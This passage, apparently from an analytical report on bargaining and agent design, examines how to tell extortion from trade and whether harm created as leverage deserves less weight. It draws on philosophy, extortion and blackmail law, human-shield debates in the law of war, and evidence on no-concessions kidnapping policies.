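Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, describes how the philosopher Hillel Steiner defines offers and threats. Let *a* be how well the target does if it agrees to a proposal, *b* how well it does if it declines, and *n* how well it would have done if nobody had proposed anything. A proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*. In the button case, *a* is $9,000, *b* is $0 and *n* is $10,000, so the proposal is a threat. Steiner calls a proposal with *a* > *n* > *b* a "throffer". A gangster makes one if he bids $5,000 for a shop worth $4,000 and threatens to burn it down if the owner won't sell. Stevens objects that a proposal can be an offer even if the target would rather decline it, as the buyer would if the piano cost $12,000.

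Trade happens when someone accepts an offer, and extortion is using a threat to get a concession. Both definitions depend on the baseline, *n*.

### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* draws extortion as a series of choices. The threatener can leave things at the default or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and if it resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. Armstrong's conditions are:

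- The threatener likes surrender best.
- The target likes surrender less than the default.
- The threatener likes carrying out the threat less than dropping it, and less than the default.
- The target likes the executed threat less than the default.

Without the last condition, the threatener may only be threatening to walk away from a deal, which is a normal part of negotiation. The kidnapper meets all four conditions. The builder does not meet the third, because he wants the road.

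Whether the seller is trading or extorting depends on the default. If the default is no sale, a buyer who pays $9,500 is $500 better off than at the default, so the seller is trading. But if the default is a sale at $7,000, halfway between their valuations, paying $9,500 leaves the buyer $2,500 worse off than the default, and no sale leaves each of them $3,000 worse off. The seller then meets every condition for extortion, although she has said and done the same things.

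Armstrong sees this as the main reason extortion is hard to identify. When management wants to cut pay, the union can say the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent wages, and management can say the default is a profitable company. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know it. That seems true of people who already share some norms, but strangers with very different values may share none, and each side will argue for the default that makes its own demands look like trade.

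*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* asks why the default should matter, since it can no longer happen by the time the target is deciding whether to pay. Yet without a default to compare against, leaving somebody's car intact would look like a charitable gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be a name for proposals that people intuitively feel they should reject. If so, the rule "never give in to blackmail" is little help to a designer, because applying it depends entirely on that intuition. One commenter replies that the threatener could have chosen the default, and is more likely to choose it when the target is committed to refusing.

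### What a reputation for paying does

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bases a test on that connection. A proposal is extortion if the target is worse off when others expect it to accept, and trade if the target is better off. Parents known to pay ransoms attract kidnappers, while a buyer known to pay for pianos attracts piano sellers. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what the normal state of affairs is.

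The answer depends on what the target has a reputation for. A reputation for buying pianos helps the buyer, but a reputation for paying $9,500 hurts him if the seller would otherwise have settled for $7,000. Christiano wants people to trade with him but not to commit to taking 90% of the gains, and this seller is holding out for 92%. An employer known to give in to strikes may face more of them, but one known never to bargain may have trouble hiring.

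Whether the builder's proposal is trade or extortion depends on what other builders do. Suppose the neighbour can pay $4,000 to have a road moved. If ten builders have good reasons to build past his house, paying them leaves him $6,000 better off each time, or $60,000 in all. Other builders may hear of this and plan roads there only so that he will pay them. Each of those costs him $4,000, so fifteen of them cancel the gain. The proposal is therefore trade if there are fourteen such builders, because a reputation for paying still helps him, and extortion if there are sixteen, even if the builder at his door has the same plans and motives in both cases.

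This makes Christiano's test better suited to judging a policy than a particular harm, but a zero-weight rule has to classify particular harms. The test is also circular as a guide for the agent, because it amounts to "refuse wherever a policy of refusing would leave you better off". To apply it, the agent must already have worked out how others will respond to its policy.

### Acts that depend on the target's dislike

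Another approach is to ask whether the threatener would still do the harm if the target didn't mind it. The kidnapper wouldn't take a child if nobody would pay to get the child back. The builder would still build his road, unless he had chosen the route because the neighbour hated it.

But a strike would be pointless if the employer didn't mind it, and the seller wouldn't hold out for $9,500 if the buyer cared less about the piano. The same difficulty arises in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who rejects $10 out of $100 gives up $10 to cost the other player $90, and would have no reason to if the other player didn't care about money. A test that counts this rejection as leverage also counts ordinary resistance to a bad deal.

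*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, posted by Diffractor, has a more careful version. Each party to a bargain has a fallback, which it will carry out if the talks fail. Under one rule, the CoCo value, each side picks the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus the other's, and the two then split equally whatever they save by agreeing. In the button case, the threatener's fallback is to press the button, which leaves it with $9,500 and the target with nothing. Agreement saves $10,500, so the target keeps $5,250 and pays $4,750, which means the rule rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other.

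Diffractor would accept only fallbacks that each side would want to follow if the talks failed, given what the other side was doing. The threatener would not want to press the button, so each side's fallback is to keep its own $10,000, and the target owes nothing. The seller would keep her piano, and an equal split of the $6,000 gain gives a price of $7,000. The builder would still build if the talks failed. The union's members might do best to go back to work or find other jobs, in which case the threat of a strike would win them nothing.

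These answers are mostly sensible, though a union would be unlikely to accept the one for its own case. Diffractor calls the problem open. There are usually many possible pairs of fallbacks and no principled way to choose among them, and it is unclear how to extend the method to more than two parties. A commenter adds that parties would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining.

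### When the threatener is responding to the target's policy

Suppose everyone knows that an agent follows the zero-weight rule. Someone who hurts a hostage anyway cannot expect to influence the agent, so the harm is not leverage against it and the agent should give the harm full weight. But if the agent gives such harm full weight, threateners can influence it by causing that harm. They then have a reason to do so, which makes the harm leverage again.

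One solution is to count harm as leverage if it is meant to influence anyone at all. This would cover a threatener who kills a hostage to impress its next target. It would also cover a prison sentence that a state imposes only to deter other thieves.

A comment on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests asking what the threatener would do if it thought the target could not respond to incentives. Another commenter replies that such a target isn't well defined, because nobody has said what it does respond to. A designer could settle this by imagining a target that never gives in to threats. The agent would then have to estimate how the threatener would treat this imaginary target, which is difficult but not circular.

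The definition can still give strange results. If a child is drowning and a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull her out, his demand counts as leverage if he is a decent man who would have saved her had he thought nobody could pay. The same demand counts as an offer if he doesn't care about children and would have walked on.

### The expected course of events and the required one

Philosophers have argued about baselines since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" appeared in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick compares a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen.

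In Nozick's best-known example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and "threat" is surely the better description. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient would prefer. Michael Gorr would decide every case by the recipient's preferences. By that test, an electricity company that cut off customers who didn't pay would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

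Alan Wertheimer always uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and it coerces him if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Harry Frankfurt's work, Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. By that test, a merchant who raises his prices is only making a poorer offer. But withholding something can be a threat if the recipient badly needs it, can't easily get it elsewhere and is offered it on improper terms. The piano seller therefore makes no threat, but someone who demanded a crime in return for a life-saving drug would be making one.

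The tests give these results:

| Case | Armstrong | Christiano | Depends on dislike? | Usual course of events | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapper | Extortion | Extortion | Yes | Threat | Threat |
| Seller | Trade if the default is no sale | Trade, but extortion over the price | Yes | Offer, unless she used to charge less | Offer |
| Union | Extortion if the default is work at present pay | Depends on the reputation | Yes | Threat | Offer, if there is a right to strike |
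| Builder | Trade | Trade, unless payment attracts too many others | No | Offer | Threat, if the neighbour has a right to quiet |

The moral baseline gives attractive answers partly because it measures something other than leverage. It can condemn the builder, who would build the road even if the neighbour had no money, and it allows harm that the threatener has a right to do. Armstrong gives an example of such allowed harm in *semi open thread blackmail*. A contract for a £100 car doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer prefers black. The maker could demand extra money not to use green. The contract allows either colour, but he would use green, at a loss, only to put pressure on the buyer.

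Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, notes that most accounts since Nozick's explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. A zero-weight rule depends on why the threatener acts, which comparing the target's situation with a baseline doesn't reveal. A moral baseline also requires agreement about morality. In the animal version of the button case, the threatener sees nothing wrong with cruelty to animals, so the two sides would also disagree about the baseline.

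### Mixed motives

People often do harm for several reasons at once. The kidnapper may also hate the parents, and the strikers may also want a rest. A rule to disregard only harm created *solely* as leverage therefore doesn't apply to anyone with a second motive, even if they are open about wanting leverage.

*Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on Nozick, discusses an employer who announces that he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. As with Schelling's landowner, this is a threat if he would rather stay open, and a warning if he would prefer to close and wants them to know. The hard case is an employer who would close after such a vote but announces it to influence the result. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, since the closure would happen anyway and only the announcement serves to deter. If so, an agent that cared about the workers' jobs would count the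 closure in full.

The answer is less satisfactory when leverage is only part of the employer's reason for closing a factory. Suppose closing would save him $1 million and cost him $1.2 million, but would also frighten workers at his other factories, which is worth $500,000 to him. He would stay open if it didn't frighten them, so all of the harm counts as leverage, even though two-thirds of his benefit comes from the savings. If closing cost him $900,000 instead, he would close anyway, and none of the harm would count.

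The agent can avoid some of these jumps by giving the harm a weight of *g*, the share of it that would have happened without any prospect of influence. Suppose the builder's cheapest route would do $4,000 of harm, but he moves the road closer to the house so that it does $10,000. Then *g* is 40%, and the neighbour will pay at most $4,000 to be rid of the road. He would have paid as much to be rid of it on the original route, so the builder gains nothing by moving it.

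If the neighbour can't tell why a particular builder has come, *g* can instead be the chance that the road would have gone there anyway. With ten genuine builders and fifteen who only want his money, *g* is again 40%, so he should pay at most $4,000. Under Christiano's test, a reputation for paying neither helped nor hurt him at this same price, assuming the fifteen go away if he refuses.

However, paying changes *g*. If word spreads and forty builders come for the money, *g* falls to 20% and the neighbour should pay no more than $2,000. If he keeps paying $4,000, he ends up $100,000 worse off than if he had always refused. If he offers only $2,000, a genuine builder who needs $3,000 to move the road will go ahead, and the neighbour will suffer $10,000 of avoidable harm. The closure also remains a problem, since the weight there is still either 0 or 1. A graded weight therefore seems reasonable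 as an estimate that an agent keeps revising, but a poor choice for a permanent part of its values.

### What the law does, and why blackmail is a puzzle

Legislators have had to draw a similar line. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, lists threats that count as extortion when used to obtain property. The last, as summarised in Lumen Learning's *11.2 Extortion, Robbery, and Receiving Stolen Property*, is a threat to inflict any other harm "that would not benefit the actor", which is close to a definition of leverage. The Maine Legislature's *§355. Theft by extortion* covers threats to do any act that would badly harm someone but "would not in itself substantially benefit" the person making the threat. "In itself" presumably excludes gains from the threat, and "substantially" prevents the threatener from escaping liability because of a trivial side benefit.

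Pennsylvania and New Jersey both address strikes in a specific extortion clause instead of leaving them to the general one. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 3923. Theft by extortion*, threatening a strike to obtain property is extortion only if the demand is not for the benefit of the group the strike claims to serve. FindLaw's *The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice 2C § 20-5* has the same provision. Workers can therefore threaten to strike for higher pay, but a union official can't threaten a strike to get a payment for himself.

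*Intentionally Harming Others Without Benefit to Oneself* (2023) disputes that clause, arguing that such harm is not wrong in itself because it may justifiably benefit a third party.

Blackmail is harder to explain. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, starts from the principle that people may usually threaten whatever they may do:

| | Doing it is permissible | Doing it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening it is permissible | Bargaining | Nuclear deterrence, perhaps |
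| Threatening it is wrong | Blackmail | Extortion |

An acquaintance is allowed to tell a wife that her husband is unfaithful. If he asks the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet, he commits a crime. Yet if he has the right to tell her, he also seems free to sell his silence.

One economic explanation, which Berman traces to Douglas Ginsburg and a co-author, comes close to the idea of leverage. A blackmailer spends $200 finding a secret and charges $300 to suppress it. He has used real resources to uncover information that then stays hidden. But this doesn't explain why it is a crime to sell silence about something one learned by chance. The economists reply that exposing the secret would still cost the blackmailer something, which he could recover only through future blackmail. Berman answers that posting a photograph costs almost nothing, that the blackmailer may act out of spite, and that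 a reputation for carrying out threats is also useful in lawful business.

Armstrong describes a case that is difficult for any test based on intention. Some photographers happen to work where couples meet in secret, and sell the couples their pictures. Photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs. Eventually the only photographers left are those who profit from couples' fear of exposure, even if none of them chose the place for that reason.

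Berman's own theory treats blackmail as a form of coercion in which the blackmailer's motives are central. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) argues that this kind of account is incomplete, and that the agreement to keep quiet is also fraudulent. After decades of work, lawyers and philosophers still disagree about why the standard example is a crime.

Laws against extortion still allow some threats to destroy things that someone else values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because legislators have mostly tried to protect people and their property, and few have tried to protect one person's moral concerns from another's lawful conduct.

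A man once threatened on a website to eat his rabbit, Toby, unless the public sent him money. People are allowed to eat their own rabbits, and a court would have to read the clause about harm without benefit very broadly to cover the distress of strangers. It would also have to decide whether he would have eaten Toby anyway.

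## Does the threatener's responsibility lighten the target's?

If the man with the website had eaten Toby, most people would have blamed him, and hardly anyone would have blamed the readers who kept their money. Someone who refuses a kidnapper's demand can similarly argue that the kidnapper is responsible for the death, because he chose to kill and nobody made him do it. It may seem to follow that the target can give the death little or no weight.

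The argument that the threatener's responsibility reduces the target's conflates three claims: that the threatener is responsible for the harm, that the target does nothing wrong by refusing, and that the harm should count for less in the target's decision. A rule that gives the harm no weight depends on the third claim, but the best-known arguments support only the first or the second.

### The son and the city

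Alan Gewirth gave the fullest version of the argument in a 1981 article, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). In his example, terrorists with nuclear weapons announce that they will destroy a distant city unless a lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. People believe them because they have already murdered several prominent residents. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son, which nothing can override, not even the lives of thousands of strangers.

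The strangers have a right to life too, and could complain that Abrams is keeping his hands clean at their expense. Gewirth considers three familiar defences of Abrams and finds each of them inadequate as it stands:

- Abrams doesn't intend the deaths in the city. But manufacturers who put carcinogens in food don't intend any deaths either, and they are still responsible for the ones they foresee.
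- Abrams only lets people die. But someone who won't throw a rope to a drowning man also only lets him die, and is culpable.
- Abrams owes his mother respect as a person, which matters more than good results. But it is hard to see how he respects thousands of other people by letting them die.

Gewirth adds the principle of the intervening action. Suppose one person acts, or fails to act, and someone else later suffers harm. The first person is not morally responsible for the harm if another person acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's example is Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. On this principle, the opponents who intervened were responsible. In the same way, the terrorists are responsible for any harm to the city, and Abrams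 may refuse.

If the principle is sound, it establishes that the terrorists are to blame and that Abrams may refuse. Gewirth doesn't claim that the deaths therefore count for less. He calls it a fallacy to infer that the deaths are justified because Abrams is justified in the refusal that leads to them. The victims keep their absolute right to life, and the terrorists violate it. He also wants Abrams or the authorities to negotiate with the terrorists, hear their grievances and search for the weapons. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of notes for an ethics course, takes this to mean that Abrams should try to save both his mother and the city, and should still refuse if he can't. An agent with *w* at 0 would have no reason to search for the weapons, so Gewirth's Abrams is much closer to an agent with a refusal policy.

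Gewirth does not think people should refuse every demand. If someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a fairly unimportant promise, he says that breaking it is obviously right. Paying a $1,000 ransom is much more like breaking a small promise than like torturing one's mother, so his argument offers little support to a target that refuses to pay.

What Gewirth says about the promise is also hard to reconcile with his principle. The hostage-taker's act intervenes just as the terrorists' act does, so by that principle a person who kept the trivial promise would bear no responsibility for the hostages' deaths. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, considers a case in which Abrams refuses a much less important demand, and concludes that the principle gives the wrong result. Further teaching notes from Pomona College explain that this happens because the principle doesn't refer to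 rights, and so absolves anyone whose refusal leads to a disaster through somebody else's crime. Gewirth could restrict it to cases in which giving in would violate a right, but he would then have to explain why a principle that is wrong about responsibility in other cases should be correct in those.

Green also asks what happens if Abrams obeys. His knowing and intentional act would then come between the terrorists' order and his mother's death, so the principle, taken literally, implies that the terrorists are not responsible for her death. An exception for people who act under duress might fix this, but it would not cover Schelling's threatener, who hands the threat over to a paid agent and would escape responsibility once the agent carried it out.

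### Guilt that two people share in full

The principle treats responsibility as something one person loses when another acquires it. Anglo-American criminal law has a similar idea, the autonomy doctrine, under which a second person's free and intentional act breaks the connection between the first person's act and the harm. Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that morality should not copy the doctrine.

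In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, a death Omar believes was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. The autonomy doctrine clears Stringer of the murder. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him. Stringer's intention and the odds he foresees are the same in both cases, so Blomberg concludes that he is equally to blame in both. Omar is also fully to blame, but his guilt doesn't reduce Stringer's.

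Unlike Stringer, a target that refuses a kidnapper doesn't want the hostage to die. Its refusal is also an omission, and Blomberg leaves omissions aside. But he does suggest that someone whose recklessness or negligence brings about another person's crime can be responsible for it, though less than fully to blame. A landlord might save $50 by leaving a street door without a lock, although burglars have attacked tenants in the same street. If a burglar then attacks a tenant, the burglar is guilty of the whole crime, but few tenants would accept that this frees the landlord of responsibility.

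### Jim and the captain

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He thought consequentialists were committed to it because they care about which outcome occurs, not who brings it about.

In his example, a traveller named Jim comes upon twenty villagers tied up against a wall. A captain is about to have his subordinate Pedro shoot them, as a warning to people who protest against the government. As a courtesy to his guest, the captain invites Jim to shoot one of the villagers and promises to free the others if he does. If Jim declines, Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

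Williams objects to describing the deaths as something Jim would do to the world through Pedro, because that leaves out Pedro's own intentions and plans. He allows that Jim might in some sense be responsible for the deaths, but denies that Jim would have made them happen. He still thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. But he objects to a theory that makes this answer obvious and gives no special significance to the fact that Jim would do the killing.

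Jim's choice is hard only if the villagers' lives still matter a great deal. If Pedro's guilt made their lives count for almost nothing in the decision, Jim could easily decline.

The case also does not involve leverage, because Pedro would have shot the villagers if Jim had never arrived. A zero-weight rule would therefore count all twenty deaths in full. In a different version, the captain has rounded up twenty people who were in no danger, and will have them shot only because he wants to make Jim a killer. The rule then gives their deaths no weight. The captain is a murderer in both versions, and probably no less of one in the second.

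The threatener's guilt can't justify the zero-weight rule. An agent that discounted harm because a guilty person had freely chosen it would also have to discount the victims of jealous husbands and arsonists. A police force that reasoned this way would spend less on preventing a murder than on preventing a fatal rockfall. Defenders of the rule want to discount only harm created as leverage, so they need a reason specific to leverage. Deterrence could be such a reason, since a jealous husband does not kill to get a concession from the police, and ignoring his victims would not deter him.

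### Civilians as shields

Military lawyers have argued for years about whether one side's crime reduces the weight given to the people it endangers. Under the law of war's proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A defending force can exploit this rule by forcing civilians to stand near its weapons. Human Rights Voices' *Rule 97. Human Shields* notes that this practice has often been equated with taking hostages. Like a kidnapper, the defender endangers innocent people because the other side cares about them.

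Suppose destroying a weapons cache is important enough to justify at most 8 civilian deaths, although the law sets no such figure. The attack would kill 20 civilians whom the defender has forced to act as shields.

| Weight on each shield | The 20 shields count as | Is the attack lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 deaths | No |
| 0.5 | 10 deaths | No |
| 0.4 | 8 deaths | Yes |
| 0 | 0 deaths | Yes, and it would be with 2,000 shields |

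The United States has moved along this scale. According to Just Security (2015), the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave involuntary shields their ordinary protection from 2002 to 2013. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual of June 2015 then appeared to adopt the zero-weight position. Just Security's *A Squarable Circle*, in which Charlie Dunlap defends that position, quotes the manual as saying that harm to shields would "not prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule".

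Law professor Adil Ahmad Haque replied ten days after the Manual came out, in a Just Security article titled *The Defense Department's Indefensible Position on Killing Human Shields*. He imagines a target that a commander can strike from the north, killing 10 passersby, or from the south, killing 20 involuntary shields. If the military advantage is small, the Manual could forbid the first strike and allow the second. Haque finds this absurd, because none of the 30 people has done anything to forfeit legal protection.

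His example also works against partial discounts. If the limit is 8 deaths and each shield's death counts as 0.7, killing 11 shields would count as 7.7 deaths and be lawful, while killing 9 passers-by would be unlawful.

The 2015 Manual argued that a party using human shields "assumes responsibility for their injury". Haque agrees that the defender is responsible for exposing civilians to danger, but says this hardly means the attacker is not responsible for killing them. The Manual also argued that the enemy should not be able to increase the attacker's legal obligations by breaking the law. Haque accepts that this is unfair to the attacker. But killing the civilians shifts the unfairness onto them, while the force that used them as shields loses nothing.

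Most of the legal authorities Haque cites give shields full weight. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, one side's use of shields does not release the other from its obligations to civilians. Israel's Supreme Court has applied the ordinary rule of proportionality to involuntary shields. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, calls the zero-weight position an "extreme view" and says full protection seems to be the dominant view among experts.

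The department revised its text in December 2016, and Dunlap reports that the revision removed the disputed paragraph. Under the new text, commanders "must consider" civilians in or near military targets, according to Marty Lederman's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (Just Security, 2016). But an official told Dunlap that the department had not abandoned the idea behind the old paragraph. The revision also kept a discount for people who volunteer as shields. Commanders may consider the defender's responsibility as a factor when deciding whether harm to these volunteers is excessive.

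Haque rejects that discount too, writing in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual* that attributing responsibility in war "is not a zero-sum game". Blomberg argues much the same about Stringer and Omar. Any case for discounting volunteers surely rests on the fact that they chose the danger and can often walk away from it. Hostages did not choose it, so the discount would not apply to them even if it were sound.

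Lawyers who favour giving the civilians less weight often cite the British manual, which says that the enemy's unlawful conduct "may be taken into account" in judging whether an attack was proportionate. Haque traces the wording to the manual's general editor, A. P. V. Rogers, who had written about what a tribunal should weigh in an attacker's favour after the event. Haque thinks the passage may likewise be meant for judges rather than for commanders planning an attack. A court can reasonably blame an officer less when the enemy created the terrible position the officer was in, but this leniency does not permit later officers to count civilians for less.

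Dunlap argues mainly from consequences. He cites hundreds of Islamic State fighters who escaped from Manbij, in Syria, in 2016 by placing civilians in their convoy of 500 vehicles. The Pentagon did not fire on the convoy for fear of hitting the civilians, and Dunlap points out that the fighters survived to attack other civilians. The law review article *Chink in the Armor* similarly argues that attackers should never let shields stop them from reaching a target, so that using shields becomes pointless. Haque answers that if the attack goes ahead anyway, the defender is no worse off for having used shields. A defender that gains politically from civilian deaths may still want civilians there.

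Dunlap also suggests a compromise in which a commander would count every shield at full weight but treat discouraging the tactic as part of the military advantage. Suppose the commander has good reason to think that striking the cache would deter the enemy from using shields and so save 15 other civilians. In the simple example, the advantage would then justify 23 deaths instead of 8, and an attack that killed 20 shields could go ahead. Haque objects that the law recognises only concrete and direct advantages, and that hopes about deterrence are too speculative to qualify. Whoever is right about the law, Dunlap's method requires the commander to say how many people the policy is supposed to save, which giving the shields no weight does not.

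The comparison with threats is imperfect, because an attacker kills the human shields with its own weapons, while a target that refuses to pay leaves the killing to the kidnapper. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die could condemn the attack and still permit the refusal. But that difference affects what the attacker and the target may do, and Haque's point that the victims have done nothing to lose their protection applies equally in both cases.

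### Adopting a policy that will leave some hostages dead

A target surprised by a single demand can say that the kidnapper forced a terrible choice on it, but a target with a policy of refusal has made part of that choice beforehand, knowing that the policy will sometimes fail. It resembles Gewirth's food manufacturers in one respect, since it can predict a number of deaths without knowing who will die.

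A discount at this stage affects which policy the target adopts. If the target gives harm to hostages a weight of *w*, the earlier condition for preferring refusal becomes

*r* × *e* × *w* × harm < *q* × concession

Suppose the demand is $1,000, the harm to the hostage is equivalent to $100,000, and *q* is 0.9, so a known payer expects to lose $900. As before, assume paying always saves the hostage.

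| Weight on the harm | The target refuses if *r* × *e* is below | Expected harm it will accept to save $900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | $900 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | $1,800 |
| 0.1 | 9% | $9,000 |
| 0 | any level | no limit |

If the target gave the hostages' suffering a weight of 0.1, it would let them suffer harm up to ten times as great as the loss it avoided. The kidnappers would be guilty, but their guilt is a strange reason for the target to value its own money more highly relative to the hostages' lives.

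If the target is choosing only for the sake of hostages, partly discounting harm created as leverage doesn't change which policy is better. In the earlier example, paying led to 100 captives and refusing led to 5 deaths. Both harms were created as leverage, so a partial discount reduces them in the same proportion. If the target gives them no weight at all, it has no reason to prefer either policy. A discount therefore never helps hostages when the target is choosing a policy, and it hurts them whenever the target's money is also at stake, because the harm to them then counts for less against the money.

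The target might still want to discount the threatened harm later, to help it refuse when a real demand arrives. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this unnecessary for deterrent threats. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) quotes him as arguing that the disadvantages of carrying out a threat, weighted by the probability of having to do so, already enter into the decision to make it. If making the threat was rational, he thought, so is carrying it out after it fails. The same reasoning applies to a policy of refusal. Those who doubt that people would keep to such a policy may prefer to change the agent's values, but they would be doing so to strengthen its resolve, and the kidnapper's responsibility doesn't help with that.

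Uncertainty is one reason for refusing that can look like a discount. Gewirth points out that terrorists may not do what they threaten, and may do it even if Abrams obeys. If there is a 30% chance that a kidnapper will cause $10,000 of harm after a refusal, and no chance if the target pays, the target should count the expected harm of refusing as $3,000. The 30% already reflects the kidnapper's freedom to change his mind, so halving the $3,000 because he acts freely would count that freedom twice.

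The nature of the demand also matters. Torturing a parent is terrible whatever the reason, so Abrams has a strong reason to refuse even if every life in the city counts in full. The badness of the concession should be weighed against those lives, as Dunlap's deterrent benefit should.

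## Does a known refusal to pay reduce threats?

Refusing threats and giving no weight to harm created only as leverage both rest on the prediction that threateners will mostly leave an agent alone once they know it won't give in. Governments, families and companies have tried refusing to pay, with mixed results.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the group murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official.

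Jenkins (2018) reviewed the policy's record for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* Kidnappers seized 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, along with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies of refusal, while France and Germany reportedly pay.

These totals don't show that refusal attracts kidnappers, because they leave out how many people of each nationality were in danger. If 100,000 Americans and 20,000 French citizens had worked in dangerous places, the French would have run twice the risk. The trend over time is also unclear. Kidnappers took 66 Americans in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, while the declared policy stayed the same. With about eight cases a year, a change of two or three could easily be due to chance.

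New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. According to Jenkins, it covers 1,185 Western hostages held between 2001 and 2016. It attributes the kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, came to a different conclusion. They modelled kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and looked for points at which the rate changed. They applied the model to the United States and Britain, to the rest of the European Union, and to ten countries that reportedly pay. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' success in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

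Following the same countries over time is better than comparing nationalities because it accounts for lasting differences, such as the number of Americans abroad. But other conditions can change at the same time. For example, al-Qaeda's kidnappers expanded into former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to catch than Americans. That could have raised the number of both ransoms and kidnappings, even if neither caused the other. Eight of the ten paying countries are also in the European Union group, so the similar results for those two groups are not independent.

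The difference between the refusers and the payers was also smaller than their reputations suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. A government might deter more kidnappers than the United States has if neither it nor its citizens' families and employers ever paid.

Kidnappers had good reasons to doubt the American policy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Other governments released prisoners in exchange for Americans, and the United States did not stop families and companies from paying. In 118 of the 356 American cases nobody identified the kidnappers, and Jenkins thinks most were criminals looking for cash. Such criminals would not have cared whether Washington or the victim's employer paid.

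Some kidnappers didn't need a concession. Uruguay's urban guerrillas, the Tupamaros, kidnapped people for publicity and often made no demands. The government refused to negotiate, and the kidnappings continued. A group that gains recruits or attention by killing a hostage falls outside Schelling's definition of a threatener, since it would not prefer to back down.

In Argentina, the government refused to pay ransoms, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead of officials. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Counting only kidnapped officials would have made the policy look successful.

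Jenkins finds little historical evidence that refusing to pay reduces kidnappings, and somewhat better evidence that paying encourages them. Guerrillas in Brazil won the release of 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador they seized in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador they seized that December. But catching kidnappers seems to matter more than either policy. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

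### What happens to the hostages

Refusal is more clearly associated with what happens to hostages after their capture. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of their British ones and 12% of Western hostages other than Americans. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that such groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

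Combining these figures with the estimate by Brandt and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose kidnappers seize 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay, and would have seized 64% to 87% more if it had paid.

| Policy and death rate | Seized | Killed | Survive captivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, with 12% killed | 164 to 187 | 20 to 22 | 144 to 165 |
| Refuse, with the British rate of 32% | 100 | 32 | 68 |
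| Refuse, with the American rate of 47% | 100 | 47 | 53 |

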